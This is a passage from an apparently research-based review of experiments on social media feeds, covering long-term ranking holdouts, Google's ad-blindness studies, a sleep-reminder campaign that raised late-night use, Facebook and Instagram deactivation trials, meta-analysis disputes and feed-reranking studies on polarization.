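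Effects change in size over time more often than they change in sign. On social media, a ranking change takes about a month to reach half of its eventual effect on the number of daily users. If the effect follows an exponential curve, 15% of it will be visible after one week, 28% after two weeks and 88% after three months. By the approximation used earlier, detecting an effect at 28% of its final size takes about 13 times as many people as detecting the full effect. A two-week test could therefore fail to detect a loss of users that would be obvious by the end of the year.

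The effects of a change to a platform can grow or fade over time. When YouTube made its home page recommendations more varied, more people watched at least one video a day, and this increase grew over more than four months. Pinterest tested badges, the small counters on an app's icon, for over a year. The badges raised the number of daily users by 7% at first but by only 2.5% later. In a 21-month experiment at the music service Pandora, the effects of changing the number of advertisements could more than double between the second month and the end of the first year.

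### Years on a chronological feed

Several platforms have kept randomly chosen users on chronological feeds for months or years. Cunningham and colleagues report that these users spent substantially less time on the service and were less likely to keep returning than users with engagement-ranked feeds, and the gap did not close. If engagement ranking raised short-term activity by gradually wearing people out, the users with chronological feeds should eventually have caught up.

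| Platform and start of test | Duration of the measurement | Effect of the chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter, 2016 | Holdout still running years later | About 38% fewer impressions a day |
| Facebook, 2018 | 10 days | 3% less time spent, and still falling |
| Facebook, 2020 | 3 months | 20% less time spent on average |
| Instagram, 2020 | 3 months | 10% less time spent on average |

The 2020 tests are better known for their findings on political attitudes. All four results concern time or impressions, both of which can fall even if people visit just as often. The evidence on return visits comes from the platforms' reports to the workshop, which contain no figures.

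These experiments are strong evidence that modern ranking retains users better than newest-first order, but weaker evidence that engagement predictions alone do so. The ranked feeds used the platforms' full formulas, including quality terms, and most of the "chronological" feeds kept some quality filters and rules about variety. On Twitter, the rate of "marginally abusive" impressions was about 8% higher in the chronological group than in the ranked group. The chronological tests and Facebook's experiment with fewer filters are compatible if predicting engagement and filtering out junk both help retain users.

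### Isolating a change in users

When the results of a long experiment drift, the cause may be a change in the users or something else. Google needed to tell these causes apart to study ad blindness, people's tendency to stop noticing or clicking on ads after seeing too many poor ones. The opposite tendency is called ad sightedness. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) explain the method they developed for Google's search advertising.

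Suppose one group sees the usual number of ads for three months while another sees twice as many. The second group will probably click on more ads because there are more to click on. This direct effect is much larger than any gradual change in people's willingness to click, and it fluctuates with the season and with other updates to the search engine. The researchers found it practically impossible to correct for those fluctuations with a statistical model.

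Instead, they treated both groups identically once the three months were over. If the group that used to see more ads now clicks on 9 ads per 100 searches, and the other group clicks on 10, the difference must come from how the earlier months affected users, since both groups now see the same number of ads. They also treated both groups identically for a similar period before the experiment, to check that the groups were alike to begin with.

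This design produces no result until the treatment has ended, so Google added a second comparison. Each day, it randomly chose a fresh set of users to receive the extra ads for that day only. These users saw the same number of ads that day as the long-term group, but only the long-term group had spent weeks getting used to them. The daily comparisons let the researchers track the change in behavior as it developed.

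In *Focus on the Long-Term*, Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) found that across ten changes to Google's ads, people's willingness to click moved toward a new level along a roughly exponential curve. They attribute this to how relevant the earlier ads had been and how good the pages behind them were. Because they identified users by browser cookies, which people can delete, they checked whether the results might reflect some peculiarity of long-lasting cookies. They thought this unlikely, partly because the effects grew with exposure and depended on the quality of the ads.

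Google acted on these findings in 2011, when it changed its advertising auction to account for an ad's long-term effect on users. Over two years, it also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half. Hohnhold and colleagues report that the cut benefited both users and the business, even though short tests might have favored more ads.

The same method could help show whether a feed changes its users' tastes, which the simulations of induced preference shifts could not establish. With a personalized feed, however, two groups that return to the same ranking software may still see different posts, because the system has spent months recording different behavior from each. Any remaining difference between the groups could come from the users or from the system's estimate of what they like.

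### A sleep reminder that increased late-night use

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analyzes an attempt in spring 2022 by one of China's largest short-video platforms to persuade users to go to bed. The platform recruited 28 celebrities to record friendly videos, most under thirty seconds long, telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. It had more than 400 million daily users, and a typical user spent about 1.8 hours a day on it.

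The experiment ran from April 29 to May 6. The platform randomly assigned 10% of its users to the campaign. When these users opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m., the system added a fixed bonus to the score of every reminder video. The bonus made a reminder more likely to appear and ended once the user had received one. Luo and colleagues tracked 100,000 users from the campaign group and 100,000 from the control group, all of whom had used the app on the first day. About 18.5% of the campaign group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the control group.

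During the experiment, the campaign group's late-night use was 14.75% higher than the control group's, and its total use was 2.18% higher. These averages include the many people who never received a reminder. If the reminders caused the whole difference, they raised late-night use by about 93% among the people who received one because of the campaign. Luo and colleagues also compared the groups' weekly use, which gives slightly different figures for the campaign itself.

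| Period | Difference in total use | Difference in late-night use |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign week | +2.1% | +13.8% |
| Week 1 after | +0.9% | +6.9% |
| Week 4 after | +0.9% | +5.0% |
| Week 6 after | +0.9% | +4.8% |
| Week 8 after | No clear difference | +3.6% |

The evidence of a lasting effect is much stronger for late-night use than for total use. In three of the first six weeks after the campaign, the difference in total use was not statistically significant at the 5% level. The reminders may also have worked as intended for some people. Among those who had not used the app at night in the week before the experiment, late-night use was about 2% lower in the campaign group, but the difference was only marginally significant.

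Unlike the Facebook and YouTube results, this effect did not change sign over time, so a one-week test would have shown that the campaign was backfiring. Surprisingly, the effect lasted for two months after the bonus ended.

Luo and colleagues think that the campaign accidentally retrained the recommender. If the system underestimates how much someone likes celebrity videos, it shows that person few of them and gets little evidence of its mistake. Their model also assumes that changing the ranking has a cost, so the system ignores small corrections. The reminders broke this cycle by making it show people something it would normally have left out, which the researchers call forced exploration. In the model, the system revises its estimate of a user's taste as follows:

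new estimate = (1 − w) × old estimate + w × true preference

The weight w given to new data is larger when the data are more informative. Suppose that celebrity videos would make up 6% of a user's ideal feed, but the system estimates 2% and changes the feed only when its estimate moves by more than 1 percentage point. In an ordinary week, w might be 0.1, so the estimate rises to 2.4% and the feed stays the same. If the campaign raises w to 0.5, the estimate rises to 4% and the system starts showing more celebrity videos. It keeps showing them after the campaign because it has a better estimate of what the user will watch.

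People's feeds stayed different after the bonus ended, as we would expect if this explanation is right. Over the next eight weeks, the share of gaming videos in the campaign group's recommendations was 3.9% higher than in the control group's, the share of anime was 2.5% higher, and the share of videos about books was 2.4% lower. Across 38 categories, the biggest gains tended to be in those that had often appeared alongside celebrity content before the campaign.

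Luo and colleagues also tested whether the celebrities had instead acted as advertisements for their own kind of entertainment, by separating what the system recommended from how often people watched what it recommended. People became more likely to watch recommended videos in almost every category, with no clear link to celebrity content, whereas advertising should have made them keener on celebrity-related videos in particular. The researchers take this as a sign that the system had also become better at choosing videos within each category. Use of live streams, which the short-video feed does not control, stayed the same, so the campaign probably did not make people more attached to the app as a whole.

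Another test gave weaker support for the model, which predicts that the feed should change most for people whose interest in celebrities was uncertain. Luo and colleagues divided users into five groups by how much celebrity content they had been getting. The share of such content rose by 1.1% and 1.7% in the second- and third-highest groups, and hardly changed in the highest. This fits the prediction, but none of the differences from the highest group was statistically significant.

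The increase in use is better established than the explanation for it, because the explanation rests on patterns found after the randomized comparison. It is hard to see how the system could learn so much from one boosted video when the average user in the control group was already getting about eight celebrity videos a day. The system also uses the time of day to choose videos, so people who had started staying up later might have received a different mix even if the system's estimate of their tastes had not changed. Luo and colleagues accept that they cannot fully rule out a stronger general attachment to the platform.

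The experiment clearly shows the risk of trying to reduce use through a system that learns from use. Any response to a wellbeing message can become training data, and a recommender that maximizes engagement will use those data to increase it. Luo and colleagues found that people spent more time on the app between 1 and 5 a.m., but they did not measure sleep or wellbeing, so they do not know how many of those people would otherwise have been asleep.

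### When use and welfare diverge

One very long experiment at Facebook shows that time spent can be a poor measure of how much people value a service. Starting in 2013, the company randomly assigned a small share of new accounts to a group that saw almost no ads. The trial ended in June 2025, according to the AEA RCT Registry's *Experiment Registration for The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*. In 2022, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues surveyed 53,166 people from the two groups in 13 countries for *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (2024). In the week before the survey, users with ads had spent 9.4% less time on Facebook than users without them.

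The researchers then asked each person whether they would give up Facebook for a month in exchange for a randomly chosen sum, worth between $5 and $100 in the United States. They selected 2% of the answers to carry out, which gave people a reason to answer honestly. The median price for giving up Facebook was $31.04 among users who saw ads and $31.95 among those who didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The survey was large enough that it would probably have detected a difference of more than $3.18. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that ads may draw people's attention away from Facebook, in which case less time on the site would not necessarily mean a worse experience.

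People may demand a lot of money to give up a habit they regret, so the price of giving up a service does not measure wellbeing either. Facebook asked about wellbeing more directly in 2018, after its ranking had begun to favor "meaningful social interactions". It surveyed 100,000 people to compare those who had the new ranking with a holdout group that had kept the old one for six months. Cunningham and colleagues report that the survey found no difference in general wellbeing. If the two groups were equal in size, it could usually have detected an effect of about 0.02 standard deviations. But both groups had feeds ranked largely by predicted engagement, so the comparison could not reveal any harm common to both rankings.

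## Experiments in which people quit or cut back

Outside researchers usually can't change how a platform ranks its posts, but they can run deactivation experiments. They pay randomly chosen users to stay off the platform for a set time, then compare them with users who carry on as usual or take a shorter break. The contrast between these groups is much larger than the contrast between two rankings in Facebook's 2018 survey.

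### Four weeks without Facebook

For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019) asked 2,743 American Facebook users how much they would want to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks, ending just after the November 2018 midterm elections. The 61% who asked for less than $102 entered the experiment. A randomly chosen group received $102 to deactivate, and the rest kept using Facebook. Compliance exceeded 90%, and more than 98% of participants completed the final survey.

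The break improved an index of wellbeing, which included happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety, by 0.09 standard deviations (SD). This is about 25–40% of the effect of psychological treatments such as group training and individual therapy. In replies to daily text messages asking how they felt, people who took the break also reported feeling better than those who didn't, but the difference could have been due to chance. About 80% of the people who deactivated agreed that the break had been good for them.

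Their scores on an index of news knowledge also fell by 0.19 standard deviations, and they spent 15% less time on news because they didn't replace what they used to get from Facebook. Their political views became less polarized, by 0.16 standard deviations on an overall index. The change in affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own political side and toward the other, was too small to distinguish from chance.

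Several weeks after the payments ended, the people who had deactivated reported using the Facebook app 11 fewer minutes a day (22% less) than the control group. The payment they wanted for staying off Facebook another four weeks had also fallen, by up to 14%. Allcott and colleagues suggest that Facebook may be habit-forming, or that people had discovered they enjoyed life without it more than they expected. Either way, the time people spent on Facebook before the experiment was an imperfect guide to what they would want after a month without it.

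Even so, people wanted most of their original price to stay off Facebook. The median user had asked for $100 for the first month, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Facebook was simply making people miserable. The comparison excluded the 39% who wanted $102 or more, who may have had the most to lose by leaving.

### Six weeks off before the 2020 election

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports on later, far larger trials with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. Meta employees helped run the trials, but the outside academics took no pay and had the final say over the analysis and the text.

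The researchers offered 27% of participants $150 to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the election. Everyone else got $25 to stay off for the first of those weeks. The short break meant everyone knew they were in a deactivation study, so this knowledge was less likely to explain any difference between the groups. It also means the results measure the effect of five additional weeks away.

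Participants reported how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed and anxious. The longer break improved an index of the three answers by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. The Facebook result is very unlikely to be due to chance. The Instagram result is less certain because the researchers tested 61 outcomes, most of them political, and with that many, some would look significant by chance. After they adjusted for this, the Instagram effect did not meet the significance threshold they had set in advance.

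Both effects are small. On the original scale, which runs from 0 ("never") to 4 ("all of the time"), the three feelings changed by an average of 0.038 points. This is equivalent to one person in 26 going from feeling happy "sometimes" to "often" while nobody else changed. An average psychological intervention improves wellbeing by 0.27 SD, so the effect of the Facebook break was about 22% as large and that of the Instagram break about 15%.

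A trial needs about 4,400 people per group to have a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.06 SD, by the approximation used earlier. Allcott and colleagues found seven earlier experiments that kept people off social media for at least a week, and the largest had 1,955 participants in total. The experiments' estimates ranged from 0.02 to 0.47 SD, with a precision-weighted average of 0.11. The estimate of 0.47 came from a trial with 140 people. A trial that small can reach statistical significance only if its estimate is large, so published estimates from small trials tend to be too large.

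About a quarter of the participants in 2020 also let the researchers track which phone apps they used. Deactivating Facebook reduced their time on it by 37 minutes a day, but their total time on apps fell by only 9 minutes. Deactivating Instagram freed 20 minutes a day, and all of it seems to have gone to other apps. The 2018 experiment found that people spent less time on other online activities too, but that finding relied on self-reports.

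The 2020 trials mainly compare Facebook and Instagram with the apps people used instead, including TikTok and YouTube, which also rank by predicted engagement. If those apps affect mood in similar ways, the trials understate the effect of giving up all such feeds at once.

Young women seemed to benefit most from leaving Instagram. The effect among women aged 18 to 24 was 0.111 SD, more than twice the estimate for any other group. The Facebook effect was larger among people over 35. The researchers had not planned these comparisons, and the differences among the Instagram groups were only marginally significant. They found no clear difference between heavy and light users of either platform, although heavy users gave up more.

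The election could have made the break more valuable than usual. The control groups' mood was 0.07–0.09 SD worse around the vote than before it or in December. But if escaping political posts were the main reason for the improvement, people more involved in politics might have benefited more than others, and they did not clearly do so. A bigger uncertainty is who took part. Meta invited 10.6 million Facebook users, and about 1 in 530 joined the trial. The researchers weighted the sample to resemble ordinary users in education, party and other measured traits, but they could not correct for unmeasured traits that make someone willing to give up Facebook for $25 a week.

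### Habit and self-control

Lower use after a break could come from a weaker habit or from something people learned while they were away. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) designed an experiment to measure habit separately from self-control problems. They define habit formation as use today increasing the desire to use tomorrow, and a self-control problem as using more now than one would have chosen in advance. They call the combination digital addiction. Habit formation and self-control problems can each exist alone, and a habit need not be harmful.

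In 2020, researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones and used an app to record their screen time, including time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. To test for habit, they paid a randomly chosen group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks.

| Period | Difference in daily use from the control group |
|---|---|
| Three weeks with payments | −56 minutes |
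| First three weeks afterward | −19 minutes |
| Next three weeks | −12 minutes |

Without habit formation, use should have returned to normal as soon as the payments stopped. The reasoning is the same as in Google's studies of ad blindness. But the feeds were personalized, so some of the difference might come from the recommenders, which had less recent behavior to learn from and may have chosen less gripping posts.

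To test for self-control problems, the researchers gave another random group a tool for setting a daily time limit on each app. In most cases, people could not override a limit immediately after reaching it. Nobody paid the group to use the tool, but 78% set limits low enough to restrict their use and kept them until the final weeks. People who always stick to their plans would have no reason to want such a tool. The group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks.

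Participants had good but incomplete insight into their own behavior. They correctly predicted that the payments would reduce their use even after the payments ended. But when the researchers announced the payments three weeks in advance, people hardly cut back before they began, although a weaker habit would have made it easier to earn the money. They cut back only 12% as much as the researchers' model predicted for people who fully accounted for habit. The control group also kept underestimating its future use, by about 4%, even when reminded of its recent use. These errors are modest, but in the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, errors of this kind would keep people returning to moreish content.

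Allcott and colleagues combine the two experiments in an economic model and estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. This is more than twice the 22 minutes that people cut with the limits, because habit multiplies the effect over time. In a simplified example, each extra minute of use leads to another 0.54 minutes later. The 22 minutes then lead to about 12 more, which lead to 6 more, and so on, for a total of about 48.

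The 31% estimate depends on the model's assumptions, including that habits fade at a constant rate and that the limits removed self-control problems entirely. If the limits removed only part of the problem, the true share would be higher. The setting also matters, because the experiment took place early in the pandemic, when people were spending more time on their phones, and before short videos spread to most platforms.

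Participants also varied widely around the average. In a 2026 policy brief also titled *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song report that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% of participants did not want to change how much they used their phones.

The payments improved overall wellbeing by 0.09 SD, mainly because people could concentrate better and were less distracted. Happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety did not clearly change. The limits improved wellbeing by 0.04 SD, which could have been due to chance. So people can spend far more time on an app than they want to without becoming measurably unhappier, at least over a few weeks. A platform that judges its feed by time spent would count the unwanted 48 minutes the same as the rest.

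### Using a platform because everyone else does

People might also keep using something they dislike because their friends use it. Such people could have perfect self-control and still wish the platform would disappear. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) tested for this in 2023 with more than 1,000 American college students.

The researchers first asked students how much money they would want for deactivating their TikTok or Instagram account for four weeks while everyone else kept using theirs. They then asked the same question, but supposing that all the other participants at the same university had been asked to deactivate too. Finally, they asked whether students would want to be paid, or would pay, to have every participant's account deactivated, including their own.

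| Choice | Average value to TikTok users | Average value to Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Keep own account while others stay | $55 | $47 |
| Keep own account while others are asked to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Keep everyone's accounts, including own | −$24 | −$6 |

The negative values mean that the average user would pay to have the platform shut down on campus for a month. Subtracting the top row from the bottom one gives the value of being the only one without the platform, compared with a month in which nobody has it. That value is −$79 for TikTok and −$53 for Instagram. Having TikTok along with everyone else is worth −$24 by the same comparison, so the average user loses less by staying, which explains why these students do. Students who said they wished they could deactivate the platform for themselves and their friends most often said they kept using it because they feared missing out.

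The share of users who would rather be without a platform depends on the question. When real money was at stake, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would have paid for a month without the platform on campus. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, report that 33% of TikTok users and 57% of Instagram users said they would prefer to live in a world without the platform. A month's break on one campus is a smaller commitment, which could explain why fewer TikTok users wanted a world without the platform, but not why more Instagram users did.

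To check whether these answers reflected a general dislike of phones or technology companies, the researchers ran the same experiment with map apps, which have no social side. Students placed a high positive value on keeping maps for everyone, and only 5% said they would prefer a world without them.

The campus-wide deactivation was less certain than the individual one because the researchers promised to carry it out only if they could recruit two-thirds of a university's students. Instagram users put the chance of this at about 45%. Those who thought it more likely placed an even lower value on the platform's existence, so doubt probably made the results less negative. The sample is a more serious limitation. Only 57% of those who began the TikTok survey and 46% of those who began the Instagram survey agreed to join the deactivation study, and people who already wanted a break may have been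 more likely to agree.

If the result holds more widely, retention is weaker evidence of satisfaction, and longer experiments would not fix this. In a platform's holdout experiment, participants' friends stay on the platform, and the prices in Facebook's ad-free experiment came from people who were considering leaving while everyone else stayed. Neither method can show whether users would be happier if everyone left together.

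Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring Markets for Network Goods* that people valued other social apps substantially more when they considered a ban that would remove everyone from TikTok than when they considered quitting alone. A ban might therefore push people toward other feeds more than the individual deactivation experiments suggest.

### Why the meta-analyses disagree

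Dozens of smaller trials have also asked people to quit social media or cut back. Meta-analyses average the results of such trials. Most of the meta-analyses discussed here report Hedges' g, the difference between groups in standard deviations, corrected for small samples, so their results are on the same scale as the effects above.

The title of *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (2025) reports a benefit, but Lemahieu, Vander Zwalmen and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of social media abstinence on affective well-being and life satisfaction*, found no effect on how people felt or their satisfaction with life. Each paper combined ten studies. Burnell, Meter and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of social media restriction*, and *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health* (2026) drew on many more.

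| Meta-analysis | Studies | People | What participants did | Improvement (g) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* | 10 | 1,491 | Quit or cut back | Depression 0.25 |
| Lemahieu and colleagues | 10 | 4,674 | Quit | No clear effect on mood or life satisfaction |
| Burnell and colleagues | 32 articles | 5,544 | Quit or cut back | Wellbeing 0.17 |
| *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health* | 35 | 7,160 | Any restriction of at least 24 hours | Depression 0.22, anxiety 0.19, wellbeing 0.36 |

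Some of the disagreement may come from measuring different outcomes, since a break could relieve symptoms of depression without making people more satisfied with their lives. But the 2026 review found a larger effect on wellbeing than on depression, which doesn't fit this explanation well. Its estimate for wellbeing is very imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.63).

Quitting may also work less well than cutting back, because it removes contact with friends. In the ten trials on depression, cutting back had about twice the effect of quitting, and only the effect of cutting back was statistically significant. The difference between the two could still have been chance, and Burnell and colleagues found no consistent difference. *Am I Happier Without You?* (Liu, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) found a small benefit across 20 trials, but it included programs with counseling or cognitive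 behavioral therapy, which can help people whether or not they spend less time on their phones.

Chance also has a large effect on the results because most of the trials are small. The ten trials on depression averaged 149 participants. With about 75 people in each group, a trial can reliably detect only effects of about 0.46 SD or more, nearly twice the average effect that the meta-analysis reports. Individual results therefore vary widely, and the average depends heavily on which trials the researchers include.

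In the 2020 election trials, 31,282 participants completed the final survey, more than in all four meta-analyses in the table combined, so none of those averages can include these trials. The Facebook estimate is also more precise than the seven earlier ones, whose confidence intervals were on average 4.6 times as wide. Weighting trials strictly by precision would give the Facebook trial about 20 times the weight of a typical earlier one and pull the average toward 0.06.

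A dispute over an earlier meta-analysis shows how much such choices matter. Chris Ferguson, a psychologist at Stetson University, combined 27 experiments and found no statistically significant average effect on mental health. Zach Rausch and Jonathan Haidt argue in *The Fundamental Flaws of The Only Meta-Analysis of Social Media Reduction Experiments* that errors in the data hid a benefit of reducing use. Haidt has prominently argued that social media has damaged young people's mental health.

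The critics' most convincing example is an experiment in which 40 people spent half an hour on each of four activities. Social media made their mood worse, but sitting in a quiet room with nothing to do made it even worse. Ferguson treated the quiet room as the control and recorded the experiment as the strongest evidence in the collection that social media is beneficial. One of the experimenters, Andrew Lepp, supported the critics' description of the study. Ferguson replied, "I'm comfortable with my interpretation of your data", but agreed to correct the sample size, which was listed as 80.

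In another trial, people who cut back by 30 minutes a day for two weeks reported less depression and more life satisfaction. Ferguson recorded the effect as zero, explaining that most differences between the groups were not significant and that the averages were close by the six-month follow-up. The critics also object that Ferguson's paper does not list the outcomes that went into each study's score, so nobody can reproduce the calculation.

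Some of the critics' other corrections are more debatable. They would exclude a trial in which students cut back on Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat but spent more time on messaging apps, and that standard would also exclude the 2020 Instagram trial. They report only errors that made social media look less harmful, so a neutral audit might have changed the average by less. Still, the later and larger meta-analyses by other researchers mostly find, as the critics did, that cutting back has a positive average effect. The effect they find is small, and Burnell and colleagues describe their own result as only weak support for restricting use.

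The 2026 review also estimates that a short-term worldwide reduction in social media use could plausibly relieve 17.5% of cases of depressive symptoms. This figure extrapolates to the whole world from the average result of trials that mostly lasted one to three weeks and involved people of college age. It also assumes that very many people would cut back at once, which none of the trials tested.

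### What quitting leaves unanswered

Participants know whether they have quit a platform such as Instagram, and there is no placebo for quitting. Those who expect to feel better after a break may report feeling better for that reason alone. *The Impact of Social Media Use Interventions on Mental Well-Being*, a 2023 review, rated 22 of 23 studies as low quality, largely because of this problem and the way they selected participants. The 2020 trials reduced the problem by giving the control group a short break, but people still knew whether their break would last one week or six.

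A break of a few weeks can only undo harms that fade within a few weeks. If years of scrolling have cost someone friendships or changed their political beliefs, a month away may not restore them. The trials could also overestimate the benefits of quitting, since a pleasant break might lose its appeal after a year. Longer interventions had larger effects on depression in the 2026 review, but Burnell and colleagues found no consistent pattern by length.

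Few participants were under 18. Where researchers reported age, the samples in the meta-analyses averaged about 24, and the largest trials enrolled only adults. These studies therefore provide little direct evidence about the rise in distress among teenagers over the past fifteen years. Meta also ran its own deactivation study but did not publish it.

Deactivating an account removes the ranking system, but also friends' photos, event invitations, groups, arguments, advertisements and the habit of checking for likes, all of which come with a chronological feed too. Losing the engagement ranking might account for most of the 0.060 SD improvement from leaving Facebook, or for hardly any of it. It's even possible that the ranking improves the site and that people still feel slightly better without Facebook. To separate these possibilities, researchers need to keep people on the platform and change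 what it shows them.

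## Experiments that change what the feed shows

Twitter let its users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one, so researchers could compare two versions of the same person's feed. In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American users for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). A browser extension saved the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person and the ten newest tweets from accounts they followed. The researchers shuffled the two sets together and asked participants about each tweet.

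| Difference between the ranked and chronological feeds (SD) | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Hostility toward the other political side | Not asked | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | Not asked | −0.17 |
| Reader's wish to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Overall, participants slightly preferred the tweets ranked by an algorithm that learned from people's engagement, but they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed. The algorithm showed them angrier political tweets than they said they wanted.

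Milli and colleagues expected the ranked feed to make people happier and less angry, because Twitter tested its algorithms for retention, and pleasant posts should bring people back. Readers reported more happiness, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety.

Participants rated their reactions to single tweets, so the ratings don't measure whether anyone was still angry the next day. Participants also had to consider every tweet, while ordinary users scroll past many of them. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users overall. The differences don't seem to come from participants' biases, since GPT-4, a language model, gave the tweets similar ratings for anger and hostility.

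X has since replaced the ranking system that Milli and colleagues studied. According to PPC Land, the model it introduced in January 2026 is based on the design of Grok-1, a language model made by Musk's company xAI. By August, replies counted for much less relative to likes than they had in 2023. Moon (2026), in *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow*, reports that a change in July boosted replies from followed accounts in comment sections.

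In November, X added labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click. Mick found that the December code looks up these labels when it builds a feed, and that predicted replies do not count in favor of a post labeled as soliciting them. He could not confirm that X had turned on the final switch. The code also contains a 70% penalty, not yet active, for strangers' posts that attract unusually many reposts or link clicks, a pattern X calls "negativity". Such changes may have reduced anger in the feed since 2023, but only a new audit could show whether they did.

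### Null results on Facebook, Instagram and YouTube

Posts that annoy people for a few minutes may not change their opinions. To test whether changing the feed affects political attitudes, academics working with Meta altered the feeds of randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users during the 2020 American election. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) lists four of the changes: switching people to a chronological feed, removing reshared posts, showing fewer posts from politically like-minded sources, and removing political advertisements. None had a detectable effect on polarization or the other political attitudes the researchers measured.

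The chronological feeds were a substantial change that lasted three months, during which people spent 10–20% less time on the platforms. Milli and colleagues point out that the Meta researchers surveyed general attitudes weeks or months into the experiment, while the Twitter audit asked how people felt after reading a particular tweet. The results are compatible if each irritation fades quickly. A chronological feed is also an imprecise way of removing hostile posts, because it changes the rest of the feed too.

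According to Milli and colleagues, studies of YouTube found that people often reached extreme channels through their own subscriptions or links on other websites. Critics had long suspected that YouTube's recommendations led viewers from ordinary political videos to extreme ones.

Experiments with recommendations have also found little polarizing effect. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2024) used bots to separate the system's influence from viewers' choices. The bots copied real people's viewing histories and then followed only the recommendations, which on average led them to less partisan videos than those people went on to watch. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), a YouTube-like site gave some users politically slanted recommendations, which hardly changed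 their opinions.

However, studies that use brief sessions or bots cannot detect gradual changes in a person. Evidence that people reach extreme channels through subscriptions doesn't rule out the recommender's influence either, because they may have subscribed months earlier to channels it recommended.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues directly targeted hostile posts in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024). They recruited American X users in the summer of 2024 and used a browser extension to send each person's feed to a language model. The model checked political posts for eight attitudes, including hostility toward the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. A post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four. Hostile posts made up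 about a third of political posts and 10.6% of the whole feed.

After three days without any changes, the researchers ran two randomized experiments for a week. In one, with 727 people, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the treated group's feeds, which cut exposure to them by 91%. In the other, with 529 people, it added an average of about 11 hostile posts a day. Participants rated how warmly they felt toward the other party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100 degrees.

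| Change to the feed | Warmth toward the other party after the experiment | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer hostile posts | +2.1 degrees | +0.2 to +4.1 |
| More hostile posts | −2.5 degrees | −4.8 to −0.2 |

Each result only just reaches statistical significance, so the true effects may well be smaller. But two separate experiments shifted feelings in opposite directions, as predicted, which is unlikely to be chance. Participants' expectations probably don't explain the results either, since 74% noticed no effect of the extension on their experience.

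The extension also placed short surveys in the feed. People who saw fewer hostile posts rated their anger about 5 points lower on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more rated it about 5 points higher. The survey after the experiment found no clear difference in emotions. Feelings about the other party still differed the day after the experiment, but Piccardi and colleagues did not test whether the difference lasted longer.

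Neither change had a clear effect on time spent, visits, likes or reposts, although small effects are possible. If X had tested the two rankings on the usual engagement measures before launch, it might have concluded that they were equivalent. In this sample, people engaged more with political posts than with others, but no more with hostile political posts than with moderate ones. An algorithm could therefore increase hostility simply by showing more political posts.

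### Five rankings on three platforms

Stray and colleagues tested whether such effects last longer than a week. They held a competition for new ranking algorithms, chose three entries and added two of their own. Their browser extension changed the feeds of American adults on Facebook, Reddit and X between September 2024 and February 2025. The study included 9,386 people, with a control group that kept the platforms' own rankings.

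| Algorithm | What it did | Change in affective polarization (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning | −0.015 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same and moved down insults and outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced some political posts with ones that defied party stereotypes | −0.020 |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both parties | −0.011 |
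| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable news outlets | −0.044 |

Together, the five algorithms reduced affective polarization by 0.027 SD. On the feeling thermometer, the gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other narrowed by 1.5 degrees, from an average of about 40. This change by itself was significant only at the 10% level. People seemed to feel slightly warmer toward the other party and slightly cooler toward their own. Someone who hoped for more goodwill between the parties might count only the added warmth toward the other party as an improvement.

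The 0.027 SD effect has a p-value of about 0.02, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in fifty. But Stray and colleagues had chosen ten main outcomes in advance, and a strict correction for that many tests would require a p-value of 0.005 or less. Participants with the new rankings also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 SD, and that result would pass the stricter test. The decline came mainly from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, perhaps because news is often depressing and the inserted posts came from accounts people hadn't chosen to follow.

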